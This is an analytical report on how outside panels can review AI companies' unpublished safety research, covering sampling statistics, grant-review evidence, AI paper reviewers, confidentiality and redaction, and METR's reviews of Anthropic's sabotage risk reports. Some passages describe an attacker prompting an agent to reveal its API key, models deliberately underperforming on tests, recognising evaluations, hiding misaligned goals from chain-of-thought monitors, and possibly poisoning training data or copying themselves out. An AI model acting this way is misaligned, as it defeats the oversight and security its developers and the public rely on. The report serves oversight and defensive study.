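Careful reading cannot make up for an incomplete inventory. If the organisation leaves three of the six flawed projects off the list, a panel with good summaries still has a 91% chance of finding at least one of the other three. The panel could then reasonably believe that its method had worked, even though neither the summaries nor the random draw could have led it to half the serious flaws. It should therefore test the inventory against records that the managers under review did not prepare for the panel.

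A small draw can also give false reassurance. Suppose the panel reads eight of 108 unflagged projects and finds nothing wrong. Even if a deep read never missed a flaw, the panel could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 30% of the unflagged projects were flawed. The draw would be good at exposing widespread hidden flaws, but a clean result would be weak evidence that there are none.

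The flagged projects can make the whole portfolio look worse than it is. In the example with good summaries, the panel finds flaws in about 21% of the projects it reads closely, while the true rate for the portfolio is 5%. A newspaper that reported 21% as the organisation's error rate would overstate it about fourfold.

### How research funders select in stages

Funders screen applications in stages mainly to save work. Wellcome, a British health charity, halved the burden of written review this way, according to the *Review of peer review*, which the consultancy Technopolis wrote for UKRI. But Technopolis also cites a study of the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme that concluded the first stage had to reject at least 65% of applications to reduce the total work. Technopolis also warns that short outlines may contain too little information for a sound judgement.

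A stricter first cut could have changed which proposals were funded by the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder. In its first funding round, three scientists scored each of 480 proposals, and the best 152 went on to two other scientists, a patient and another stakeholder such as a nurse. A panel of 21 people then discussed the top 98 and chose 25. Shepherd and colleagues report that only 13 of those 25 had been in the top 25 after the first stage.

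Because PCORI kept about a third of the proposals, later reviewers could still choose the other 12. But they never saw the 328 it rejected at the first stage. If PCORI had also sent them a few of those at random, it would have learned something about how many good proposals the first stage rejected.

Reviewers can also return applications that scored badly to consideration. The Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs (CDMRP), which fund medical research through the US defence health system, review applications in two stages. Scientists first judge each application's merit. A second panel then compares applications for relevance and for the balance of the whole portfolio, so its work is closer to portfolio review than that of most grant panels.

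The National Academies' *Programmatic Review* describes how the second tier works. A primary and a secondary reader make a preliminary judgement of each application before the meeting. The programme's manager decides which applications the panel will discuss, based partly on their first-tier scores, but any panel member can add another application by "championing" it. The panel decides by majority vote and returns to undecided cases at the end.

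A screening panel could let members champion unflagged projects in the same way. This would help if a member knew something that the summary omitted, but it would also let members pursue their own interests, a problem that a random draw avoids.

In CDMRP's arrangement, the first panel's errors can also go uncorrected, because the second panel is not supposed to judge scientific merit again. Some first-tier reviewers told the National Academies that they did not understand how the second panel used their scores. In a review of finished research, reviewers who read the work in depth should be free to reject a first reader's opinion, and everyone should know beforehand what a flag means.

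Gregorius, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *The peer review process for awarding funds to international science research consortia*, watched a panel choose ten partnerships between British and African institutions over two years. Three panel members scored each eligible application, and the panel shortlisted 34. At least five outside specialists reviewed each shortlisted application before the panel met. The number of eligible applications is 78 in the study's abstract but 73 in its methods section.

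At the meetings, the panel spent an average of 13 minutes on each application in the first year and 9 in the second. Members knew the applications well but differed over what the criteria meant. One thought scientific quality came first and building research capacity in Africa was a tiebreaker, while another thought even the best science would not win funding without capacity building. The funder clarified its written criteria for the second year, but some ambiguity remained.

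Members of a screening panel could disagree in the same way about what makes a flaw "serious". They could test their definition on a few projects before screening the rest, and compare their reasons as well as their scores.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Jerrim and De Vries, who found a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers' scores for 4,000 social science proposals. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

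Averaging several reviewers' scores makes the result more reliable. If the scores of any two reviewers correlate at r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of n reviewers as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r at 0.2, reliability is 0.33 for two reviewers, 0.56 for five and 0.71 for ten, so each extra reviewer adds less than the one before. Technopolis notes in its review for UKRI that several studies put the best upper limit at five reviewers, though those studies covered only certain kinds of programme.

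A Canadian study in Shepherd and colleagues' review suggests that at least ten reviewers are needed for the best agreement. In that competition, a committee of 11 ranked 32 proposals, and pairs of reviewers separately scored them in depth. Agreement between the two methods on what to fund had a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With so few proposals, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.70.

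Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. In Australia, two simplified processes that used fewer reviewers and gave them less to read made the same decision as the official process for 72–74% of proposals. But if two panels each funded one in five proposals at random, they would agree 68% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same proposals.

Reviewers can also come to agree more without judging proposals any better. Shepherd and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an 11-minute training video for reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 among people who watched the video and 0.61 among those who did not. But the participants did not review any proposals, so the video may only have taught them to use the rating scale in the same way. Two readers can likewise agree about a project because its summary misled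 them both.

Averaging readers' opinions can do harm when a panel is looking for errors. If one of five readers discovers that a team analysed the wrong data file, the panel should check the file, whatever the other four think. Averages are more useful for questions of merit, such as whether a project was worth doing.

Research on better ways to run reviews is limited. Only three of the 83 studies in Shepherd and colleagues' map were randomised. They looked closely at eight studies of new methods and found that simpler processes could save time and money, but that nobody had properly assessed the effect on review quality.

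### Why finished research is different

These results apply only partly to finished research. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the work will succeed, and experts can reasonably disagree. Reviewers of a completed project can sometimes settle a dispute by using its data and code to rerun the analysis. They might therefore agree more often about a project's flaws than funders' reviewers do about a proposal's promise, but the grant studies do not test this.

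Another difference is that funders look for the best proposals, while screening panels look for flawed projects. PCORI funded 25 of 480 proposals, or about 5%, which is also the share of flawed projects in the invented example. But PCORI's applicants had every reason to advertise their strengths, whereas a team whose safety test went wrong may prefer to leave that out of its summary. Grant review has no close parallel to the example's 10% sensitivity, at which screening misses most flawed projects.

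A funder can sensibly drop weak applications early, but a dull project can contain a serious error as easily as an exciting one. A funder also need not check that its list of projects is complete, because applicants submit their own proposals.

The findings about how people behave in panels probably apply better, because reviewers of finished work can also interpret criteria differently or run short of time.

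### Language models as first readers

Screening could take up much of a short visit. In another Australian scheme that Shepherd and colleagues reviewed, committee members spent an average of 36 minutes on each proposal of up to 1,200 words. At that pace, having two people read each of 120 summaries would take 144 person-hours, or 18 eight-hour person-days. The 2024 panel on DOE's physics facilities had about 33 person-days for its first meeting. A panel of that size would have less than one person-day left for each of 16 deep reads, even if it spent no time on interviews or writing.

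Language models could do some of this first reading, and could work from whole records instead of summaries. They do quite well when the criteria are explicit. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, three models screened titles and abstracts to find eligible studies for five reviews of medical and economic research. Two, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review and reduced the screening work by more than 60%. The third, Qwen 2.5, saved more work but missed between 11% and 23% of eligible studies.

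Choosing proposals depends more on judgement. In a national funding call, a language model excluded more than half of the proposals that the committee selected, according to *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026). When a model screens first, experts can still reject the weak proposals it lets through, but they never see the good ones it excludes.

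*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, limits this danger. Two human experts quickly check the proposals that a model scores lowest, and the foundation rejects one without full review only if both experts also judge it weak. A screening panel could similarly let a model flag projects for a deep read but never clear one on its own.

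Finding flaws is a different task from picking eligible studies or promising proposals. Researchers have tested it more directly by planting errors in real papers and counting how many AI reviewers catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of reviewing papers with various models. *To Err Is Human* (2025) covers a single AI checker, and *ProReviewer* (2026) introduces another system and compares it with rivals.

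| Trial | Test material | Errors found by the best system | Its weakest result by type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 errors in 15 preprints | 70.6% | 46.7%, for citations |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 errors in 15 preprints | 81.1% | 57.8%, for citations |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 papers from eight fields | 71.6% | 47.3%, for small changes to mathematics |
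| *To Err Is Human* | 90 errors in AI papers | 60.0% | 53.8%, for cross-references |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 papers with one error each | 27% | 24% |

The low score in the last row may be partly due to the system's small model and partly to the kind of errors tested, which changed a finding, result or conclusion. An error also counted as found only if the final review listed it as a weakness. The system sometimes identified an error in its log but left it out of the review, so a panel should keep a model's working notes.

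Instructions can greatly affect how many errors a model catches. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and 61.0% when given detailed instructions. It could run code in both cases, but it wrote scripts to check the numbers only when given the detailed instructions. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. *FLAWS* (2025), another test with planted errors, asks models to identify errors, which earlier research had found more effective than asking for a general review.

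For most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. This rate is easy to misread because it is a share of flags, whereas the 10% in the invented example is a share of sound projects. Skepthical raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper.

Many such flags are correct. *To Err Is Human* reports that human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes its checker flagged in 60 published papers, an average of more than four per paper. A panel that gave every flagged project a deep read would therefore read nearly every project. It would need to set a threshold for seriousness, but people and models may judge seriousness differently. The checker rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes as more substantive and the humans rated 86 that way, but only 62 received that rating from both.

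Panels could also rank projects by the number of comments a model makes on each. Nguyen and colleagues found that their best system made more comments on the weaker of two papers in 83% of pairs. But they paired papers from opposite ends of the quality scale, such as a highly cited paper with a rejected one that never appeared elsewhere. An organisation's own projects may be harder to tell apart.

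Using several models helps somewhat. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in the same system caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors individually, and 83.3% together. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have caught more than 99% together. The models evidently overlook many of the same errors, so the independence assumption would fail for a panel that used two of them as its readers.

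A person and a model may make a better pair of first readers than two models would, because they seem to focus on different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI comments on 70 papers and found that humans wrote 39% of all comments, but 80% of those about novelty and other matters affecting the whole paper. The models commented more on technical details.

These trials also have weaknesses. Language models planted the errors in both of the larger trials, so the errors may be easy for other models to notice. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid. Zubeldia and colleagues relied mainly on models to decide whether a reviewer had found an error, and a human checked those decisions for only one paper.

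Zubeldia and colleagues also did not test whether AI reviewers notice missing controls or inadequate experiments, which is what a panel would most want to know. If a team has removed every sign of a failed test from its summary, neither a person nor a model can detect the test from that summary. Models could search internal records instead, as investigators had them do with transcripts at OpenAI, but only if the organisation hands over the records.

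Zubeldia and colleagues also warn that people could exploit the known weaknesses of AI reviewers. A team that knew which model the panel used could run it on a draft summary and revise the draft until the model no longer flagged it. The panel could still select that project through the random draw, which does not depend on the summary.

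## How can reviewers see secret material and still publish?

A deep read requires much material that a company would not publish. The company can bind reviewers to secrecy, control who reads the material and where, or give reviewers answers instead of documents. These arrangements make leaks less likely, but most also prevent reviewers from checking something.

### Nondisclosure agreements and clearances

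In a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a reviewer promises not to reveal what the company shows them. An NDA can stop reviewers from telling anyone what they found, though it does not limit what they may examine. METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was "all under NDA", according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR had no right or duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and it asked people not to call the work an audit.

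METR signed another NDA when it reviewed an Anthropic safety report in 2025, but that time it published its conclusions. Reviewers should therefore settle what they may publish before they start, while they can still refuse the job.

A security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information, granted after a background check. The radiation committee wanted any secret research on people to require approval from outsiders with clearances. Clearances reduce the risk of leaks, but they limit who can serve on a panel, and a cleared reviewer still can't publish a secret document until the government declassifies it. Most trade secrets at AI companies are not classified, so clearances would seldom apply. METR does its own background and reference checks when it hires people.

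### Reading on the premises and in a small team

A company that makes reviewers read in its offices can keep copies from leaving and record which files they open. But the reviewers may be unable to recheck a document while they write, or to show it to a colleague who knows more about the subject. They may also need to return when new questions come up. The Hugging Face investigators went back to OpenAI partly to clarify how the company had assembled the data it gave them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

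A company can also limit how many reviewers see its material. In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of a risk report, a company's own written argument about how much risk its AI systems pose. The report covered the danger that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team at first had to keep the material from the rest of METR, though it could eventually share information about the report with METR's core staff. The team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, and Anthropic later let it talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

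Restricting who knows a secret makes a leak less likely, but an isolated team may make a mistake that a colleague outside it would have spotted. A panel could reduce the risk of such mistakes by asking for one or two more people to see the evidence behind its most important conclusions.

### Written answers and staff interviews

METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that a company confirms or denies in writing. One of its ten main items was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability during tests. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. Anthropic had to explain each answer briefly. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

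A checklist lets a company keep the underlying records private, but requires it to give definite answers on points it might otherwise have left vague. Reviewers can't tell from an answer whether it is true, though, and even an honest company can get one wrong.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure could teach a model to leave its worst intentions out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. If METR had not followed up, it might have relied on the first answer.

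Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) it had used for newer models. It also explained some of its method, but METR could not directly verify the estimates, even after follow-up questions.

METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee could easily be unaware of a problem in another team.

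METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers. This is a good way to catch false answers, because employees who know better can object. But it leaves fewer people to interview who don't already know what their employer has claimed. A panel that wants both checks should probably interview employees before showing them the answers.

### METR's confidentiality rules

Companies also have to trust reviewers to protect what they learn. In February 2026 METR published a description of its rules, which sort information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a single internal group can see. Staff begin the names of documents and chat channels with the level, so nobody has to remember it.

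METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its maker the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or read its output. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its analysis code that only those researchers can open.

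The rules also cover less obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on the screen outside a conference room, or a staff member's bet on a public prediction market about something they have inside knowledge of. Even a truthful denial can reveal a secret, because if METR's staff said which models they couldn't access, a listener could work out which ones they could access. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

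These rules also limit what METR's staff can say publicly. Staff must base comments about AI companies on public information, and outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. A reviewer who has seen several companies' unreleased models may be unusually well placed to judge such a claim, but may have to stay silent about it.

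Outsiders advise METR on security, and it carries out security tests and audits at least once a year. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* gives the results of one such check, in which the auditing firm Insight Assurance concluded that METR had suitably designed the security controls on its evaluation platform as of 1 August 2025. The firm did not test whether the controls worked over a longer period. The check also excluded areas where developers try out software and the controls at Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform.

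### The stolen key and the exposed database

METR had two security incidents within months of publishing its rules. According to METR (2026), in March 2026 a researcher with no access to sensitive information was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled the login. An attacker found the site and told an agent to reveal its API key, the code that gives a program access to a company's models.

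Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits, which the developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use models heavily and cause odd error messages. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on the key. The Insight Assurance check covered METR's official platform, so it would probably not have caught a flaw on a researcher's own server.

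In May, hackers apparently seeking money began probing METR's public systems, trying stolen passwords, scanning new services and sending deceptive messages to staff. At about the same time, METR accidentally allowed its unpublished evaluation data to be queried through a public website. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive output. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it to METR, which paid a reward.

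METR had taken the faulty service offline early in the attack, but it put it back online a few days later without noticing the flaw. The notice sorts companies' data into four categories, a simpler scheme than METR's six levels.

| Category of data | Examples | What happened, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Test results and transcripts on METR's website | Anyone could already read it |
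| Access to public models | Unpublished results, keys to public models | An attacker stole one key, and a flaw made unpublished results reachable |
| Access to sensitive models | Output from unreleased models, hidden chains of thought, keys to such models | The flaw made some output reachable, but METR believes the attackers did not obtain it |
| Highly sensitive information | Training methods, release dates, internal incidents | METR knows of no access |

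The hackers probed the faulty service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered how to exploit it. To reach the sensitive output, they would also have had to identify and download it without causing any error messages, which METR considered highly unlikely. METR's security consultant, Calif, confirmed METR's findings about the March theft. But outsiders must mostly rely on METR's account, and METR made minor wording changes to its notice after showing it to several AI companies.

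AI companies can reasonably cite these incidents when they refuse to let reviewers take material away. The March theft cost more, but the May incident is more relevant to secret research, because METR's rules protect a file only if someone has put it in the right category. METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and started reviewing any application a researcher wants to make public. A panel of academics assembled for a single review might struggle to afford similar protection, and would have good reason to read the material on the company's premises.

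### How secrets stay out of a public report

Reviewers can write a full report for the company and a shorter one for the public. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR and Redwood paraphrased some of the others. They put the paraphrases in curly brackets and added angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant. Readers could see which words were the agents' own, but they could not check whether a paraphrase was fair.

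Companies can also mark redactions. In its 2025 risk report, Anthropic showed where it had removed text, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate. Without such marks, readers who found a gap in an argument would not know whether the company lacked evidence or had redacted it.

The company usually also has a right of publication review, which lets it check a report for confidential material before publication. Anthropic reviewed METR's report this way in 2025 and made no changes. METR understood that Anthropic was checking for leaks and would not try to approve the conclusions, but this understanding was informal. It worked when METR largely agreed with the company, but METR might have wanted a written commitment if it had concluded that the models were dangerous.

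Reviewers can make publication review less worrying by listing what the company had them remove. Lucas Sato did this in an online comment about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listing details of METR's assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He thought publication review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight. By the same reasoning, a company should have less say over a report that the public relies on as oversight.

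### Four tests of a redaction

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four tests: scope, justification, balance and materiality. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) used the same tests for a risk report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Question for the reviewers | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Fairly small passages on training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote |
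| Justification | Do the reviewers agree with the company's public reasons? | Yes, the text was commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the models | Mostly, but METR would have worded one reason differently |
| Balance | Has the company weighed its legitimate interests reasonably against the public's interest in openness? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage at little cost |
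| Materiality | Does the removed text bear on the reviewers' disagreements with the report? | Only a few details comparing the models | It had little influence on METR's conclusions |

A redaction can be justified even when it removes information that matters to a review's conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic removed details that helped METR judge how far Opus 4's abilities exceeded those of an earlier model, and whether conclusions about Opus 4 also applied to Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the details secret but recommended that it summarise them. The final report said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Readers could not check the comparison, but they knew that METR's view depended partly on unpublished information.

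In the later report, Anthropic attributed one redaction to "public safety reasons", and METR thought it should have mentioned operational security too. This also mattered a little, because a company that describes protecting itself as public safety makes its secrecy sound more generous than it is, and only someone who has read the redacted passage can object to the label.

All four tests apply only to text that a company has removed from a document, so they don't cover information that was never in it. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and some of its private answers never appeared in the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them. Yet it dropped one of its criticisms after Anthropic privately explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. METR was honest with readers that private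 information had changed its mind, but they could not judge whether the explanation was good.

A panel could fix this by adding a fifth test, in which it lists each conclusion that relied on private answers and asks the company to publish or at least summarise those answers.

### What readers can infer from a redaction summary statement

In a redaction summary statement, reviewers tell the public whether anything a company removed mattered to their conclusions. The Hugging Face investigators used one to give their assurance about OpenAI's redactions, except for those noted in the report.

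METR and Redwood tried to agree with OpenAI on a public description of each redaction. A statement was meant to show whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. Readers who trust the investigators can therefore infer that the report mentions every important redaction the investigators knew of.

But the investigators were answering particular questions about what the agents did and why. The removed text might have been very useful to someone with a different question, such as whether OpenAI's managers had ignored earlier warnings.

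The statement also does not cover material that the investigators never received. They acknowledged that their data missed a small part of the agents' activity, so that part was never in their report for OpenAI to redact. The statement does not apply to OpenAI's own report on the incident either. The investigators did not see that report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside their task.

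Readers can put more trust in a reassuring statement if the reviewers were free to publish an alarming one. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact other non-public information. A contract would give readers more confidence if it also guaranteed the reviewers' right to say that something important was missing. Otherwise, a company that can redact widely might try to remove that warning too.

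### Answers from data that researchers never see

Outside researchers can sometimes study secret data without reading any of it. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three teams, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, research their own questions with records of how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes the pilot as probably the first in which outsiders ran public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

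A team of researchers wrote questions such as what task the user was working on, or whether Claude disagreed with the user. Claude answered them for each of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A program grouped similar answers, Claude wrote a short description of each group, and the system dropped any group with too few conversations or users. The researchers received only the descriptions and the numbers.

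Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes its terms for independent research teams. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and information that would help people break its rules. The agreements explicitly allowed the teams to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company, which made them clearer than the informal understanding behind METR's 2025 review. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the teams described its system, but it had no say in their conclusions.

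Anthropic also checked the output before handing it over. For each team, it altered or removed 1.8–3.3% of the groups, which covered about 3–4% of the conversations, and told the researchers why. Most of these groups described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The percentages exclude one of Oxford's questions. Anthropic withheld all the results for that question because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. It may well have been right, but Oxford's researchers could not look at the conversations to check.

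The pilot seems to have protected users well. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the results, but they could not identify anyone. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to require larger groups.

Accuracy is harder to establish. Claude will usually answer any question about a conversation, even with almost no relevant evidence. For example, it will find something to criticise in a conversation where nothing went wrong if asked to do so. The instructions for describing groups also encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour, so a group's title can sound worse than most of the conversations in it. Anthropic therefore warned the teams not to use these groups to estimate how common a harm is.

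Anthropic's staff deal with such problems by rewording their questions repeatedly over several weeks. The outside teams could not do that, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI that they could read. But WildChat users tend to use AI more casually, and some questions that worked there produced misleading results on Claude's data.

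METR had a better check for one of its questions. It asked Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would have taken without AI, then compared estimates of this kind with known times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the estimates correlated with the known times. Researchers who can't see the raw data should test their methods against known answers like these whenever they can.

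A company could use the same approach for its research. A model would read every project's data and internal discussion, then summarize them for a panel or answer the panel's questions. This is only a proposal, because the pilot covered conversations with customers rather than research.

The pilot protected users by leaving out small groups, which would work less well for a panel that may be looking for six flawed projects among 120. Hiding every result that applied to only a few projects would hide the ones the panel most needed to find, but reporting them individually would reveal more of the company's secrets. The panel would also rely on a model to interpret the company's work, possibly one the company had made.

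Some reviewers already use AI to read records that they can also read themselves. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable", but the investigators could open a transcript when a result looked odd. A panel that relied on AI summaries could keep some of this ability to check the AI's work by having one trusted member read a random sample of the original records on the company's premises.

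### Cryptographic and hardware checks

Cryptography and special hardware could let reviewers verify some facts about files they have not read. These methods have so far only been proposed for reviewing unpublished AI research. METR relied on documents, written answers and interviews for its 2025 review.

The simplest method uses a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long file from its hash. A company could calculate a hash for every research record on the day it was filed and send the hashes to an outside body. If a panel later opened a record, it could recalculate the hash and see whether anyone had changed the file since.

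If the company files 1,000 records and later alters 50 of them, a panel that opens 50 records at random has about a 93% chance of finding at least one alteration, though it sees only 5% of the records. The outside body's list would also show how many records the company had filed, so the company could not drop one unnoticed. But hashes would not expose a record that was false from the start or a project that nobody filed.

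A company could also publish hashes of its answers to an assurance checklist, so that an investigator could later confirm what it had told the reviewers. It would have to add a long random number to each answer before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could hash "yes" and "no" and see which matched.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation on a secret file gave a certain result without showing the file. In principle, a company could prove that a model with a known hash got a certain score on a safety test while keeping the model secret. Creating such a proof can take far more computing power than the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle for large models. The proof also would not show that the test was sensible or that the company had reported all the tests it ran.

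Reviewers could use secure hardware to run their own program on a company's files. A protected part of a processor, often called an enclave, runs the program without letting the processor's operator look inside, and issues a signed statement of which program it ran. A panel could use an enclave to compare the company's computing records with its project inventory and receive only a count of the entries that did not match. The panel would have to trust the processor's maker, and someone would still have to check that the company had loaded all of its records.

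## What have outside reviewers of AI companies' safety claims found?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Its reviewers relied mostly on draft documents, written answers and conversations with staff. They never rejected Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low, but they found weak arguments, a survey whose results Anthropic had miscounted and, by the last review, reason to think that its models might have crossed a warning threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, used outside reviewers to check the methods behind one of its safety tests.

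### Ten weeks on the pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 could contribute to a catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company's control. The company also made three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

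A few METR employees had commented informally on earlier drafts, but the official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft that included its planned redactions. Anthropic soon added a review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR received sample data from Anthropic's alignment assessments, which test whether a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. It also saw the internal evidence that had led Anthropic to decide Opus 4 was below one of its thresholds for dangerous autonomy.

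METR used its assurance checklist to check whether it could take the test results at face value. The checklist included the assumptions that Opus 4 did not do an unusual amount of computation between pieces of visible text, that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform on tests during training, and that training had not penalised it for writing about deception. If any of these had been false, the case for safety would have been weaker. For example, a model that fails tests on purpose looks less capable than it is, and monitors have less to read if a model can think without writing.

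METR then asked for more detail on five points.

| METR's question | What followed |
|---|---|
| How had Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors, which watch for bad behaviour? | Anthropic shared evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own data, but the behaviour in the data did not match what the monitors looked for |
| What was the "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model, and had Anthropic fixed it? | Anthropic shared evidence |
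| How had Anthropic calculated the growth in effective compute between models? | Anthropic gave details that METR could not verify |
| How much had training put pressure on the model's chain of thought? | Anthropic found that its first answer, "negligible", might be wrong |
| Had any employee blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it? | Anthropic said it had received no reports that it had broken its safety policy in relation to sabotage |

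The correction about training pressure weakened one of Anthropic's main arguments. Anthropic had reasoned that a deceptive Opus 4 would need to plan its deception in writing, where someone would probably notice. But METR concluded that, especially after such training, Opus 4 could in theory hide misaligned goals almost automatically, without written planning. METR thought this unlikely in a model with such limited abilities, but still considered it a significant objection.

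Besides revising its report, Anthropic described the problem publicly when it released a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and suggested ways to put less pressure on the reasoning of future models. The problem seems to have persisted. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a newsletter commentary on the company's August 2026 report, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

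METR could not check everything this way. It relied partly on Anthropic's compute estimates to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. If those estimates were too low, a sudden jump in ability would have been more plausible. METR had at least made its own measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete, but it had no comparable check on the answer about whistleblowers, and a worried employee might not have used the company's official channels. Conducting more than one staff interview could have helped with both questions.

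### Why the number of objections fell

METR based its final review on the draft it received on 26 October, and published the review on 28 October, the same day Anthropic published its report. An earlier version of the review had listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, which fell to 3 significant and 9 minor in the final version. An issue was significant if it cast real doubt on a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

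METR's count of problems fell from 23 to 12, but an outsider cannot tell from those totals how many Anthropic fixed. METR credits the published report with addressing many of its objections, but it also added some new ones, so more than 11 of the original problems must have gone. If four of the final 12 were new, for example, 15 of the original 23 had disappeared, and METR may have merged, reworded or withdrawn some of those itself. Anthropic also addressed some problems that METR had raised only in conversation or in other messages, and these may never have been included in either count.

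The unresolved objections mostly concerned how much the tests could reveal. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. METR thought Opus 4 might learn to recognise tests without any visible reasoning, and that Anthropic had therefore put too much trust in its alignment assessment. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison training data. Without precautions, even existing models might be able to carry out those actions.

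Anthropic had cited trials in which auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR found these trials only mildly reassuring because the flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger. They may have been easier to find than real flaws. Tests of AI paper reviewers that use planted errors have the same weakness.

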